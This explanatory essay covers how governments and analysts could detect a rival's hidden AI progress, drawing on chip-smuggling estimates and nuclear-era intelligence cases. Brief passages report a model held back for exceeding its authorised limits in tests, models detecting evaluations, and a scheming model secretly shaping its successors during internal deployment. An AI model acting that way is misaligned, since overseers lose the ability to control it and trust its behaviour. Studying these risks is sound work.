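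People linked to a rival had achieved something important, but the rumour greatly overstated what it was. The rumour still helped start a very large effort within about a day, showing how a mistaken belief about a rival can speed up a race. How much the rumour mattered is disputed. OpenAI also cites the sudden improvement in its own model as a reason for the effort. Scientific American reports Buckmaster's account that OpenAI already had a team on the problem and changed its approach after hearing about his work.

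The same dispute raised the possibility of a more direct source of information. A company whose rivals use its products could, in principle, learn things about them that no outside analyst would see. Buckmaster and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, but it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) says a core question of trust is whether scientists can safely use these tools for unpublished work.

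### Interviews, leaks and whistleblowers

Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on AI research, eight of them aimed at covert projects. He expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering to work best against covert projects. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also rates whistleblower programmes and interviews as likely to be effective, because they have strong precedents and can test many kinds of claim. Scher co-wrote that report, so it adds little independent support.

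Interviews have a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets inspectors question staff at the sites they visit. In interviews with AI researchers, an official from the researcher's own country could sit in to prevent abuse. But interviewers have to know whom to question, and people can lie. The CIA and the National Security Agency require all their staff to take polygraph tests, but scientists have not established that the tests work for screening.

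Screening every researcher would produce many false alarms, just as a satellite search would. Suppose 50 of 20,000 researchers work on a hidden project, and a test catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the others. It would flag 40 people from the project and 1,995 innocent ones. Scher therefore treats a weak signal like this as a reason to investigate further.

Written records are better evidence than a nervous answer, because researchers usually have to write down their ideas and results. Scher suggests international search warrants to obtain these records. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a similar right to demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which cannot refuse. No member has ever used this right, so nobody knows how well it would work against a government determined to resist.

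Whistleblowers can report a project that nobody outside suspected. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the money it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He adds that asylum guarantees covering a whistleblower's family might encourage people to come forward.

The chance that somebody talks depends heavily on how many people know. If each person has the same small chance of disclosing the project during some period, and they decide independently:

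chance of at least one disclosure = 1 − (1 − chance per person)^(number of people)

With a chance of 0.5% per person per year, the results are:

| People who know | Disclosure within three months | Disclosure within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.5% | 9.5% |
| 500 | 47% | 92% |

The 0.5% figure is an illustration, and colleagues' decisions are not really independent. But the calculation shows why a project that used AI workers instead of most human staff would be harder to detect, especially if it lasted only a few months.

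Outsiders also have to believe an employee's report. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* doubts that the public would take much notice if an employee announced, without evidence, that AI was now speeding up research enormously, because so many people already make exaggerated claims about AI. A commenter replied that logs, internal papers or a large body of correspondence would be more convincing, which made the essay's author somewhat more optimistic. A large set of consistent internal documents is much harder to explain without a real project than an unsupported claim, which fits an honest mistake or a wish for attention almost as well as it fits a secret breakthrough.

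### What a release shows about its maker

A released model gives a lower limit on what its maker has. Companies finish, test and use models before selling them, so the best internal model is usually ahead of the best public one. If the internal model is four months ahead and the frontier gains 15 ECI points a year, then:

hidden lead = 15 × 4 ÷ 12 = 5 points

That is nearly the difference between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. If progress inside the company has doubled to 30 points a year, the hidden lead over the same four months is 10 points.

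A constant delay between finishing a model and releasing it doesn't show up in the public record, because it shifts the trend without changing its slope. But a changing delay can look like a change in the pace of progress. Suppose a company improves steadily by 15 points a year, but over one year its delay grows from two months to six. The public sees only eight months of progress in those twelve, or 10 points, and may conclude that the company has slowed by a third. If the delay instead shrinks from six months to two, the public sees 16 months of progress, or 20 points, and may suspect an acceleration.

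OpenAI's mathematics results provide unusually clear evidence of a gap between released and internal models. Five days after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said in its Navier–Stokes announcement that it had used an internal model that was "significantly more capable" and had been in training since 28 August, before Astra's release. Astra was therefore not OpenAI's best model even on the day it came out.

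In October OpenAI published further results from an unreleased model, a set of 722 mathematical manuscripts. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and sorted the output into 372 families of related results. OpenAI said it was working towards a release but gave no date.

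A list of successes could make a model look far more reliable than it is if it omits the number of problems attempted. If each family answers one problem, the success rate was about 9%, which is still remarkable for research mathematics.

Proofs are a good way for a company to demonstrate a hidden model, since outsiders can check them without access to it. OpenAI supplied many of its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each logical step. But Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found a mismatch between the Lean and written versions of the Navier–Stokes proof. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

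The proofs are much weaker evidence about the model's other abilities, and they also reflect the resources used to produce them. OpenAI says its agents wrote about 300 billion tokens (pieces of text) across all the problems in the September effort. Most of the 722 manuscripts took far less computing, on average about what ChatGPT Pro uses in three hours of thinking. An observer can't convert either result into ECI points with any confidence.

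A model can also stay private because its developer doesn't trust it. On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. The next day OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, which it described as having nearly Astra's intelligence at a fifth of the price. An observer who tracked only OpenAI's releases would have seen the cheaper model but not the stronger one it had held back.

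OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). If that was the first public model to match the one behind the September proof, the public was about ten weeks behind. At the ordinary pace of 15 points a year, that is a gap of about 3 points. But OpenAI described the internal model's performance as a "step change", so the ordinary pace may not apply.

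A released model may have abilities that most users can't use. TecAdmin reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, both released on 9 November, use the same underlying model. Mythos 5.2 has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic offers it only to approved organisations. A test of the public version could underestimate what Anthropic can do in those fields.

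Observers can also compare a released model with the resources its maker is known to have. If a rival with few chips releases an unexpectedly strong model, the rival may have undisclosed chips or better methods, or may have learned from other companies' models. Scher proposes testing models for such unexplained gains under an international agreement. But researchers can't yet predict well how much ability a given amount of computing and research should produce, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. Scher concludes that such a test could show only that an investigation is needed.

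### Secret self-improvement inside a company

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) examines the use of models inside the companies that build them. The researchers, mainly from Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, define internal deployment as making a system available only to its developer. They argue that the most advanced systems will be deployed internally first, and perhaps only internally.

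Their main reason is that a model able to do AI researchers' jobs may be worth more inside the company than on sale, because those researchers are among the scarcest and most valuable workers an AI company has. The leading company could use its model to extend its lead, and would have less reason to let rivals see it.

Stix and colleagues see two main dangers. A model that secretly pursues its own aims could help build its successors without anyone noticing, and a company could gain enough power to threaten democratic institutions before the public knew.

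The prediction that companies might cut back on public releases has not come true so far. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together released seven models in ten days of November 2026. Instead, companies keep selling strong models while holding stronger ones back for a time. The resulting gap between released and unreleased models is harder to notice than a complete halt in releases would be.

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers the extreme case, in which a company automates its research and hides the resulting surge until its AI surpasses people in every important field. The essay calls this scenario "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning". (It uses "intelligence explosion" more loosely than the feedback model, which gives the term a mathematical meaning.)

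A company might want secrecy because it fears that a foreign state would steal the model, that competitors would race harder if they knew about it, or that its own government would shut the project down or take it over. Its government might also want secrecy, to protect a military advantage.

The most obvious objection is that too many people would know. The essay answers that a small group of senior researchers could direct thousands of AI workers, which may keep secrets better than people do. This is its best argument, and the disclosure figures above show how much difference it could make. But it applies only once AI can replace most of the staff. Before that, hundreds of people would see the company's research speeding up.

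The data centres would be visible, but the company would have built most of them before the surge began, and they look much the same whether they serve customers or run internal research. In principle, analysts could notice that a company had far more computing power than it needed to serve its customers. According to the essay, this would be very hard, because analysts would have to know how much computing power each public model needs and how heavily people use it.

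Money is a more serious obstacle. The essay's rough estimates of the cost run from $70 million to $2 trillion, with a central case of $10 billion to $100 billion. Its examples of large privately funded projects are the Channel Tunnel ($21 billion in today's money) and the Gorgon gas project in Australia ($54 billion). Both were built openly, so they show that investors will fund very large projects but not that they will fund secret ones. A company could fund a secret project more easily if it kept selling weaker models, which is close to what the leading companies already do.

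A commenter on the essay thought that the evidence so far pointed against secrecy, and that competition would reduce the rewards because cheap models can do much of what expensive ones do. He added that if only one or two companies could manage such a surge, governments would know which ones to watch.

The events of 2026 partly support him. OpenAI announced its mathematics model 11 days after training began, and publicity helps companies recruit and raise money. But METR needed internal data to measure Anthropic's acceleration, and Anthropic kept much of that evidence out of the published version. Companies seem much more likely to disclose their successes and hide the details than to hide everything. Outsiders would then know that a stronger model exists, but not how strong it is or what it is doing.

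### Disclosure rules and transparency proposals

Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union, as they stood in April 2025. In most, "deploy" could cover more than a public release, and some definitions explicitly included internal use. But a definition that a court might apply to internal models is much weaker than a clear duty to report on them.

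California has since created such a duty. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies in full to developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. They must also publish how they manage those risks. However, the summaries are exempt from public records requests, and because they cover risk, developers need not include how far an internal model is ahead of the public ones. The Act also protects whistleblowers, but mainly employees whose job is to deal with serious safety risks.

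The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a general-purpose model will exceed a set amount of training computation. That could give officials early notice of a large model. But the Act mainly governs models put on the European market, so a model that a company uses only internally may fall outside it. Neither the Act nor California's law helps much with a rival that doesn't operate in Europe or California.

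Stix and colleagues propose that companies tell selected government agencies about a model's abilities, test results and safeguards before using it internally. In return, governments could offer access to energy and better security. Sharing this information only with selected agencies would protect trade secrets, but everyone else would have to trust the agencies' judgment.

On 26 October OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved part of another Millennium problem, concerning the Yang–Mills theory of subatomic forces. It withheld the 1,147-page written proof while five outside physicists assessed it. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the physicists declared themselves satisfied on 10 November and published about a million lines of Lean code, though they did "not claim to fully understand" the written proof. Hindustan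 Times reports mathematicians' complaints that such secrecy makes needless errors more likely and can create an illusion of progress.

Inspectors inside companies could see more. Scher notes that the US nuclear regulator has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. He also suggests having AI systems read all of a company's research code and report only possible violations, which would expose fewer secrets to human inspectors. The inspectors would still have to confirm that the system had seen all the code and that nobody had fooled it. Scher warns that governments could misuse such monitoring to suppress legitimate research or persecute opponents.

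The AI Futures Project's Plan A goes furthest. It would let researchers in the participating countries see nearly all of each other's AI research and rerun the experiments, while keeping customer data and the models themselves secure. Outsiders would no longer have to guess which questions to ask, and could discover problems that nobody had thought to report. But AI companies would lose trade secrets worth enormous sums, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China.

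## Past secret programmes and mistaken estimates of rivals

Governments have seldom had anything like the access that Plan A would give them. For most of the twentieth century, they had to judge rivals' secret work from fragmentary evidence. Archives and official inquiries have since shown how accurate some of those judgements were.

### The missing fission papers

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov inferred a secret American bomb project from a lack of published research. In 1940, he and a colleague had discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without anything striking them. After Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, he trained to service military aircraft and looked for new foreign research on uranium in his spare time. Journals were still publishing other kinds of physics, but papers on fission, the splitting of atoms, had stopped appearing. He concluded that the work had become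 a military secret. According to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he wrote about it in 1941 and 1942 to his former supervisor Igor Kurchatov, to the official in charge of wartime science, and to Stalin.

The comparison with other physics made his inference much stronger, because the war alone could have explained a fall in physics papers of every kind. Many physicists had joined the army or gone to work on radar.

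But the silence couldn't show how far anyone had got. American physicists began voluntarily holding back fission papers in 1940, about two years before the US Army took over the bomb project. Flyorov drew the same conclusion about Germany, according to the Linda Hall Library. Germany did have a project, but when he went there in 1945 to study it, Soviet scientists found that it had not advanced very far, as the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* recounts. The American project, which he had inferred from the same kind of evidence, was about to succeed.

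Americans had also failed to respond to Flyorov's own discovery of 1940, and some historians think this helped convince the Soviets that a secret project existed. Ptak, a bookseller who writes about the history of science, points out that Americans may instead have stayed silent because they didn't want to correspond with scientists from the Soviet Union, which had signed a pact with Hitler in 1939.

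Flyorov's letters probably mattered less than the story suggests. The wartime science official later recalled them as an essential reason for the Soviet programme, but the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter addressed to him. The Soviet government also had better evidence from spies, who reported the British and American efforts shortly after the German invasion, according to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies*.

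Even with both kinds of warning, Stalin did little at first. The programme that began in late 1942 and early 1943 was small, according to the archivists who published a letter from Kurchatov to the secret police chief, Lavrenti Beria. Stalin made the bomb a high-priority industrial effort only after Hiroshima, according to Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*. By then his government had known about its rivals' work for nearly four years.

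### The first Soviet bomb

According to Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, American analysts judged for several years after the war that the Soviet Union could have an atomic bomb by mid-1950 but was unlikely to have one before mid-1953. The Soviets tested one on 29 August 1949, ten months before the earliest date. That was four years after Hiroshima, about half the time the main estimate implied.

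Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* explains that the analysts had very little information, and their estimates varied widely. They also didn't know how thoroughly Soviet spies had penetrated the American project. Those spies had supplied the design of the American plutonium bomb, which the Soviets copied for their first test. The Americans had needed about three years from the Army's takeover to their own first test. The analysts had reason to expect the Soviets to take much longer, because the Soviets were short of good uranium ore and much of their country was in ruins. But the Soviets knew from the start that a bomb would work and roughly how to build one.

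The CIA was also wrong about the Soviets' method. A reactor that makes plutonium needs either heavy water or very pure graphite. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* describes a secret 1951 paper on Soviet heavy water. The CIA knew that the Soviets could produce heavy water on a large scale but not that they had chosen graphite to make their plutonium. The Americans had used graphite too, so in this case the CIA would have done better to assume that the Soviets were copying the United States.

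A few weeks after the first Soviet atomic test, the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, said "I don't think we were taken by surprise". He could say this because the analysts had given an early date as well as a likely one. If they had put the chance of a bomb before mid-1950 at 5%, their forecast would have been badly wrong, but at 30% it would have been only mildly wrong. But repeated investigations at the time condemned the work of the CIA office responsible for such estimates, which had cut itself off from most of the defence and foreign policy establishment, according to Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*.

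The United States did much better at detecting the test than at predicting it. Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission had pressed for a system to detect distant nuclear explosions, and it was ready in time. President Truman announced the Soviet test about three weeks after it took place. The Soviets had said nothing about it, and Holloway thinks it might have stayed secret without the new system. According to Burr, the Soviets didn't know the system existed and had wanted to keep the test secret to avoid giving the United States a reason to speed up its own weapons work.

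The United States sped up its weapons programme after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb earlier than expected. Supporters of the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon, argued that the early test meant the Soviets might already be ahead in developing it. Truman approved its development in January 1950, against the recommendation of the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers. The United States had no information about Soviet work on the hydrogen bomb until the Soviets tested one in August 1953.

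Without such information, American physicists argued over what the Soviets could have learned from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had confessed to passing them American secrets. In 1952 Hans Bethe wrote that Fuchs's information would not have helped them, because the early American ideas about the hydrogen bomb were wrong. Edward Teller replied that the Soviets might have advanced well beyond the United States. Russian archives mostly support Bethe. Soviet scientists worked on the unsuccessful American design until early 1954, and the bomb they tested in 1953 was their own invention. But Holloway reports that Fuchs had passed on more than he admitted, and that by 1950 the Soviets had as many useful ideas as the Americans. The Soviets were close behind, and Truman's decision made them work faster.

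### The missile gap and Iraq

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile. That December, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have about 100 in service a year after the first few, and 500 within two or three years. This supposed Soviet lead, known as the "missile gap", became an issue in the 1960 presidential election. In September 1961, after a year of photographs from the first spy satellites, the agencies lowered their estimate of the existing Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. Historians usually put the true number at about four, far fewer than the United States had.

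In 1957, the analysts worked out how many missiles Soviet factories could produce and assumed that the Soviets would build that many. But the first Soviet missile was large and awkward to use, so the Soviets built only a few and waited for a better one. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting about mass production to hide this weakness. A secretive rival may therefore be further behind than it appears. An analyst would make the same mistake by calculating how many AI chips a rival could afford and assuming that the rival had bought them.

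The agencies overestimated a rival again in October 2002, when they judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion of 2003, the American-led team sent to look for the weapons found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and deceived inspectors in the 1990s, so suspicion was reasonable. But much of the newer evidence was weak. Iraq had tried to buy thousands of strong aluminium tubes, which the CIA took to be parts for machines that enrich uranium. Specialists at the US Department of Energy thought the tubes were better suited to ordinary artillery rockets, which turned out to be their purpose. A country that makes rockets would want such tubes whether or not it had a nuclear programme, so the likelihood ratio for the attempted purchase was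 close to 1.

The claim that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons relied mainly on one defector, code-named Curveball, who later admitted to lying. His interviews produced about 100 intelligence reports, which weren't independent evidence because they shared a single source.

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain about Iraq but probably wouldn't have reversed their conclusion. That seems fair for chemical weapons, given Iraq's history, but is harder to accept for the nuclear programme, because government specialists disputed the main physical evidence before the war.

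### DeepSeek's R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later, its app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in a day. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* shows that outsiders could have known a good deal beforehand. DeepSeek had published papers on two earlier models, V2 in May 2024 and V3 in December. The training cost that later alarmed investors, $5.6 million, was in the V3 paper, which had been public for about a month before the crash.

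Some information about DeepSeek's chips was also public. The company belongs to High-Flyer, a hedge fund that used AI to trade shares. The *Financial Times* reported that High-Flyer had more than 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips by mid-2022, when only four other Chinese companies had that many. In 2023 interviews, High-Flyer's founder, Liang Wenfeng, described how the fund had built up its computing power and said it had enough to pursue AGI.

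DeepSeek said that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. That is less than 12 days of work for 10,000 H800s. Even if an A100 were only a fifth as fast, the fund's known A100s could have done the same computation in about two months, so the claim was plausible on public information.

Many people misread DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure as the full cost of its model. It covered only the final training run, at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, and DeepSeek stated in its paper that it excluded earlier experiments. SemiAnalysis, a consulting firm, estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent $1.63 billion on servers, almost 300 times as much.

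CSIS argues that the efficiency of DeepSeek's models was on trend and that the surprise was who had built them. The models roughly matched the best American ones of mid-2024. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, a developer six months behind needs only 58% as much as the original developer did. It was much easier to predict that someone would make such savings than that a Chinese hedge fund's laboratory would.

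Some of DeepSeek's methods were new, but American companies had already discovered others and kept them private. This secrecy accounted for part of the gap between DeepSeek's published cost and what investors believed American companies needed to spend, so R1 looked like a larger jump than it was.

When American officials restricted chip exports in October 2022, they misjudged what China could still buy. They expected Chinese companies to be left with the V100, a chip from 2017, and assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a new chip that met the rules. But Nvidia quickly adapted its existing designs, reducing the speed at which chips exchange data but not their processing power. Former officials told CSIS that the problem was clear inside the government by December 2022, but the government didn't close the loophole until October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China over roughly that year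 exceeded $9 billion, though not all were of AI chips.

DeepSeek may still have concealed something. SemiAnalysis reported that DeepSeek had at least 10,000 H100s, which it would have had a reason to hide because Nvidia could never legally sell them in China. The analyst Ben Thompson points out that many of DeepSeek's methods suit chips that exchange data slowly, as H800s do. This is good evidence that DeepSeek used H800s, as it claimed, but doesn't rule out other chips. OpenAI also suspected DeepSeek of training on the output of its models. DeepSeek's early models often identified themselves as ChatGPT, which CSIS considers strong evidence. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the web already contained a lot of text written by ChatGPT, and a model could have learned to identify itself that way from that text.

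DeepSeek may therefore have hidden part of its resources, but it published its results and most of its methods. Even so, some commentators called R1 Chinese propaganda until researchers at American universities reproduced some of the results.

### Whether rivals would notice a leading project

In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI that far surpasses people, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that governments could identify many serious AI researchers from their papers, degrees and professional contacts. But he expected a project that was secret from the start to be harder to find than a nuclear programme, because AI research needed little special equipment. He also thought governments might know about a project without realising that it was close to success.

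The largest AI projects have become easier to see since he wrote, because they need enormous data centres. His point about recognising success has held up better. DeepSeek worked largely in public, but most outsiders paid little attention to it until it released R1.

Bostrom also compared past technological races and found that the leader was typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next competitor. If AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days or weeks, the leader would probably finish before anyone else began, but if the change took years, several projects would probably be under way at once. How much a delay in detection matters also depends on the speed of the change. Truman announced the Soviet test about three weeks after it happened, and the delay did little harm because the Soviets needed years to build a large arsenal. In Bostrom's fastest case, detecting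 a rival's progress three weeks late would leave too little time to respond.

### Why a surprise often leads to the opposite mistake

Analysts who have underestimated a rival tend to overestimate it next. The Soviet nuclear test of 1949 led to fears that the Soviets were ahead on the hydrogen bomb, and their unexpected success with missiles and satellites in 1957 made it easy to believe in a missile gap. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear programme was much more advanced than intelligence agencies had thought. Analysts were anxious not to miss such a programme again, and in 2002 they overestimated Iraq's.

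A surprise justifies some correction. Someone who expected a Soviet bomb in 1953 and saw one in 1949 should conclude that Soviet industry was more capable than they thought and that their own methods were less reliable. Less reliable methods call for a wider range of estimates in both directions, but officials in 1950 worried mainly about a Soviet lead. After R1, some commentators similarly went from ignoring DeepSeek to claiming that advanced AI no longer needed large numbers of chips, although Liang had said in July 2024 that the shortage of advanced chips was his company's main problem.

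Analysts also make mistakes by assuming a rival will take one particular route. In 1957 they expected the Soviets to mass-produce their first missile, and in 1951 they were watching Soviet heavy water. Finding no heavy water would have been weak evidence that the Soviets weren't making plutonium, because a graphite reactor doesn't need it. Analysts who watch only for giant training runs could similarly miss a rival that advances through better algorithms or by learning from other companies' models.

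Expectations also affect how people read ambiguous evidence. In 2002, analysts who already believed Iraq had a nuclear programme saw its aluminium tubes as confirmation, while specialists who started from the tubes' dimensions concluded they were for rockets. Analysts can guard against this by estimating how likely a given finding would be if the rival had no such programme, preferably before they learn what was found.

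### Where the nuclear comparison fails

A nuclear test releases radioactive material that sensors can detect thousands of kilometres away, but a data centre emits no comparable signal when a model becomes much more capable. Whether a rival is ahead in AI is also a less clear question than whether the Soviet Union had a working bomb, because a rival's AI can be ahead in mathematics and behind in everything else.

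The Soviet atomic industry employed hundreds of thousands of people in the late 1940s, counting construction workers, according to Physics Today. An AI company can do frontier research with a few thousand staff or fewer, so fewer people might leak information. But AI companies sell their models, so outsiders can test much of what a rival has built, which was never possible with bombs.

Theft would also help an AI rival sooner than it helped the Soviet nuclear programme. Soviet spies obtained a bomb design, but the Soviets still needed years to build reactors and make plutonium. A rival that stole the files of a finished AI model would need only enough chips to run it, so its abilities could rise abruptly without any of the construction or research that observers watch for.

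Famous cases are also a poor guide to how often analysts are wrong. Flyorov's inference is famous because it was correct, and few people remember the scientists who read too much into a year when a journal published little on a subject. Suppose an agency makes 200 estimates and gets 20 of them badly wrong. If historians write about half of the failures but only one in 60 of the successes, readers will know of ten failures and three successes, and the agency will seem to be badly wrong 77% of the time instead of 10%.

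People disagree about which cases were failures. Critics have accused the CIA of gravely misjudging Soviet military power and missing the signs of the Soviet collapse, as the CIA's *Watching the Bear* acknowledges. The National Interest's *The CIA Vindicated* argues that the agency did predict the collapse. A fair error rate would have to include every estimate an agency made over some period, but governments have declassified only some of them. Even with all the estimates, the rate would miss any secret programme that nobody has discovered.

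## Estimating how much computing a rival has hidden

Rivals can conceal computing power by smuggling chips, and outsiders have documented some cases and tried to estimate the rest. The United States has restricted exports of its most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

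Official sales figures leave out smuggled chips, so anyone who relies on those figures will underestimate what a rival has. Smuggled chips aren't necessarily hidden, since some may be in the known data centres of large companies. A rival could also hide chips it bought legally.

### From reported cases to a total

Epoch AI built two models. The first starts from "diversion", meaning chips that leave the legal supply chain. Epoch AI listed the cases that prosecutors and journalists had reported in 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. Some of those reports may be wrong, and some smuggling never comes to light, so the total needs adjusting in both directions:

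smuggled total = reported total × share of reports that are accurate ÷ share of smuggling detected

Epoch AI's median for accuracy is 80%, which reduces the reported total to about 226,000 H100e. The answer then depends mostly on the detection rate:

| Share of smuggling detected | Smuggled total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 80% | 282,000 |
| 60% | 376,000 |
| 25% | 902,000 |
| 10% | 2.3 million |

Varying accuracy across Epoch AI's 90% range, 61% to 94%, changes the total by a factor of only 1.5. Varying detection changes it by a factor of eight with the range in the report's main text (10% to 80%), or six with the range in a footnote (10% to 60%). The two medians are almost identical (25% and 24.5%), so the discrepancy mainly affects the lowest estimates of the total.

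The diversion model's median is 530,000 H100e, well below the 902,000 in the table, because Epoch AI also discounts individual cases. Two cases make up almost 90% of the reported total. The larger, at about 141,000 H100e, involves servers made by the American company Supermicro. In March 2026 prosecutors announced the arrest of its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme, according to Fortune (2026). He has pleaded not guilty, and the case does not name the company. Prosecutors explicitly allege in the indictment that $510 million worth of servers reached China, though other passages suggest that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth did. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of it did.

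The other large case is Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia could list only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The missing 50,000 would provide about 111,000 H100e of computing power. They haven't necessarily gone to China, so Epoch AI allows for anywhere from none to all of them being there.

Using the midpoint of both ranges lowers the reported total from 282,000 to about 191,000 H100e. With 80% accuracy and 25% detection, this lowers the estimate from 902,000 to about 610,000, which accounts for most of the difference.

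### Where the detection rate comes from

Nobody has measured what share of chip smuggling is detected. Epoch AI chose its median estimate of 25% partly by comparison with other crimes, citing detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It expects a higher rate than for drug smuggling because catching a regular chip smuggler can expose years of earlier deals. That argument is sensible, but it doesn't show whether the rate is 20% or 60%.

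The rate also has to be the share of chips detected, which can differ greatly from the share of smugglers caught. Suppose two large networks each move 100,000 H100e and 200 small ones each move 1,000, for a total of 400,000. If investigators find both large networks and 20 small ones, they have caught 11% of the smugglers but found 55% of the chips. An analyst who divided the 220,000 H100e found by 11% would estimate a total of two million, five times the true number.

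Detection rates also change with time. American officials put a hold on some of the Supermicro shipments long before prosecutors made their allegations public, and similar investigations may still be secret. The known share of 2025's smuggling should therefore rise over the next few years, even if smugglers and investigators behave as before.

A second, separate list of smuggled chips could provide a better estimate. Biologists count fish this way, by tagging some and later checking what share of a new catch has tags. The *Financial Times* reported that more than $1 billion worth of smuggled chips reached China between April and July 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 44,000 H100e. If half of those chips were also on the diversion list, that list would probably cover about half of all smuggling, or about 10% if only a tenth were on it.

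Epoch AI can't calculate this because it doesn't know how much the lists overlap. The newspaper mentioned Supermicro products repeatedly but also found servers from Dell and Asus. Even if Epoch AI knew the overlap, it could overestimate the detection rate. Large dealers are more likely to attract both reporters and police, so their chips would appear on both lists unusually often.

### Counting sellers instead

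Epoch AI's other model estimates how many smuggled chips are on sale inside China by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells. This approach comes from Grunewald and Fist's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research organisation.

Grunewald and Fist started from a *Wall Street Journal* report, whose reporters had found about 70 sellers and contacted 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist put the true number of sellers between 38 and 150, and annual sales per seller between 204 and 12,000 chips. Near the middle of both ranges, 75 sellers with sales of 1,560 chips each would sell 117,000 a year. The total is under 8,000 at the bottom of both ranges and 1.8 million at the top. After allowing for other kinds of smuggling and for the chance that their whole approach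 was wrong, they estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024.

Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for servers and 75 for single chips. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for single-chip listings. Multiplying those averages by the number of listings gives about 98,000 chips. This total is only weak support for the main estimate because it assumes that sellers who gave no figure had as much stock as those who did. Some listings may also have been fake, and large deals probably never appeared online. Grunewald and Fist treat the listings mainly as evidence that a market exists.

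Their estimate may be too high, because they modelled ways large-scale smuggling could succeed and say they probably understated the difficulties. In 2023 the same researchers gave a 50% chance that a concerted effort would bring in more than 12,500 chips in 2024. New reporting later led them to an estimate 11 times that number. Nobody knows the true figure for 2024, so the increase doesn't show how wrong the forecast was.

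For 2025, Epoch AI widened the range to between 20 and 200 sellers. It also raised its totals to include chips that never pass through such sellers. Its resulting median estimate for the two years was 700,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

This second total does little to settle the argument over the detection rate, because the market evidence behind it allows such a wide range. Dividing the 226,000 H100e from the diversion list by 700,000 gives a rate of 32%, but dividing by the low and high ends of the range gives 98% and 10%.

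### Combining the two models

Epoch AI drew thousands of random values from each model and averaged them in pairs, giving more weight to the diversion model. Even so, the result of 660,000 is closer to the resale model's 700,000 than to the diversion model's 530,000.

This happens because both models allow for a few very high totals. Suppose each model gives equal probability to totals of 100,000, 200,000 and 600,000, so both have a median of 200,000. If an analyst averages every pair of values, taking one from each model, the median of those averages is 350,000. Epoch AI acknowledges that its method raises the median and narrows the range.

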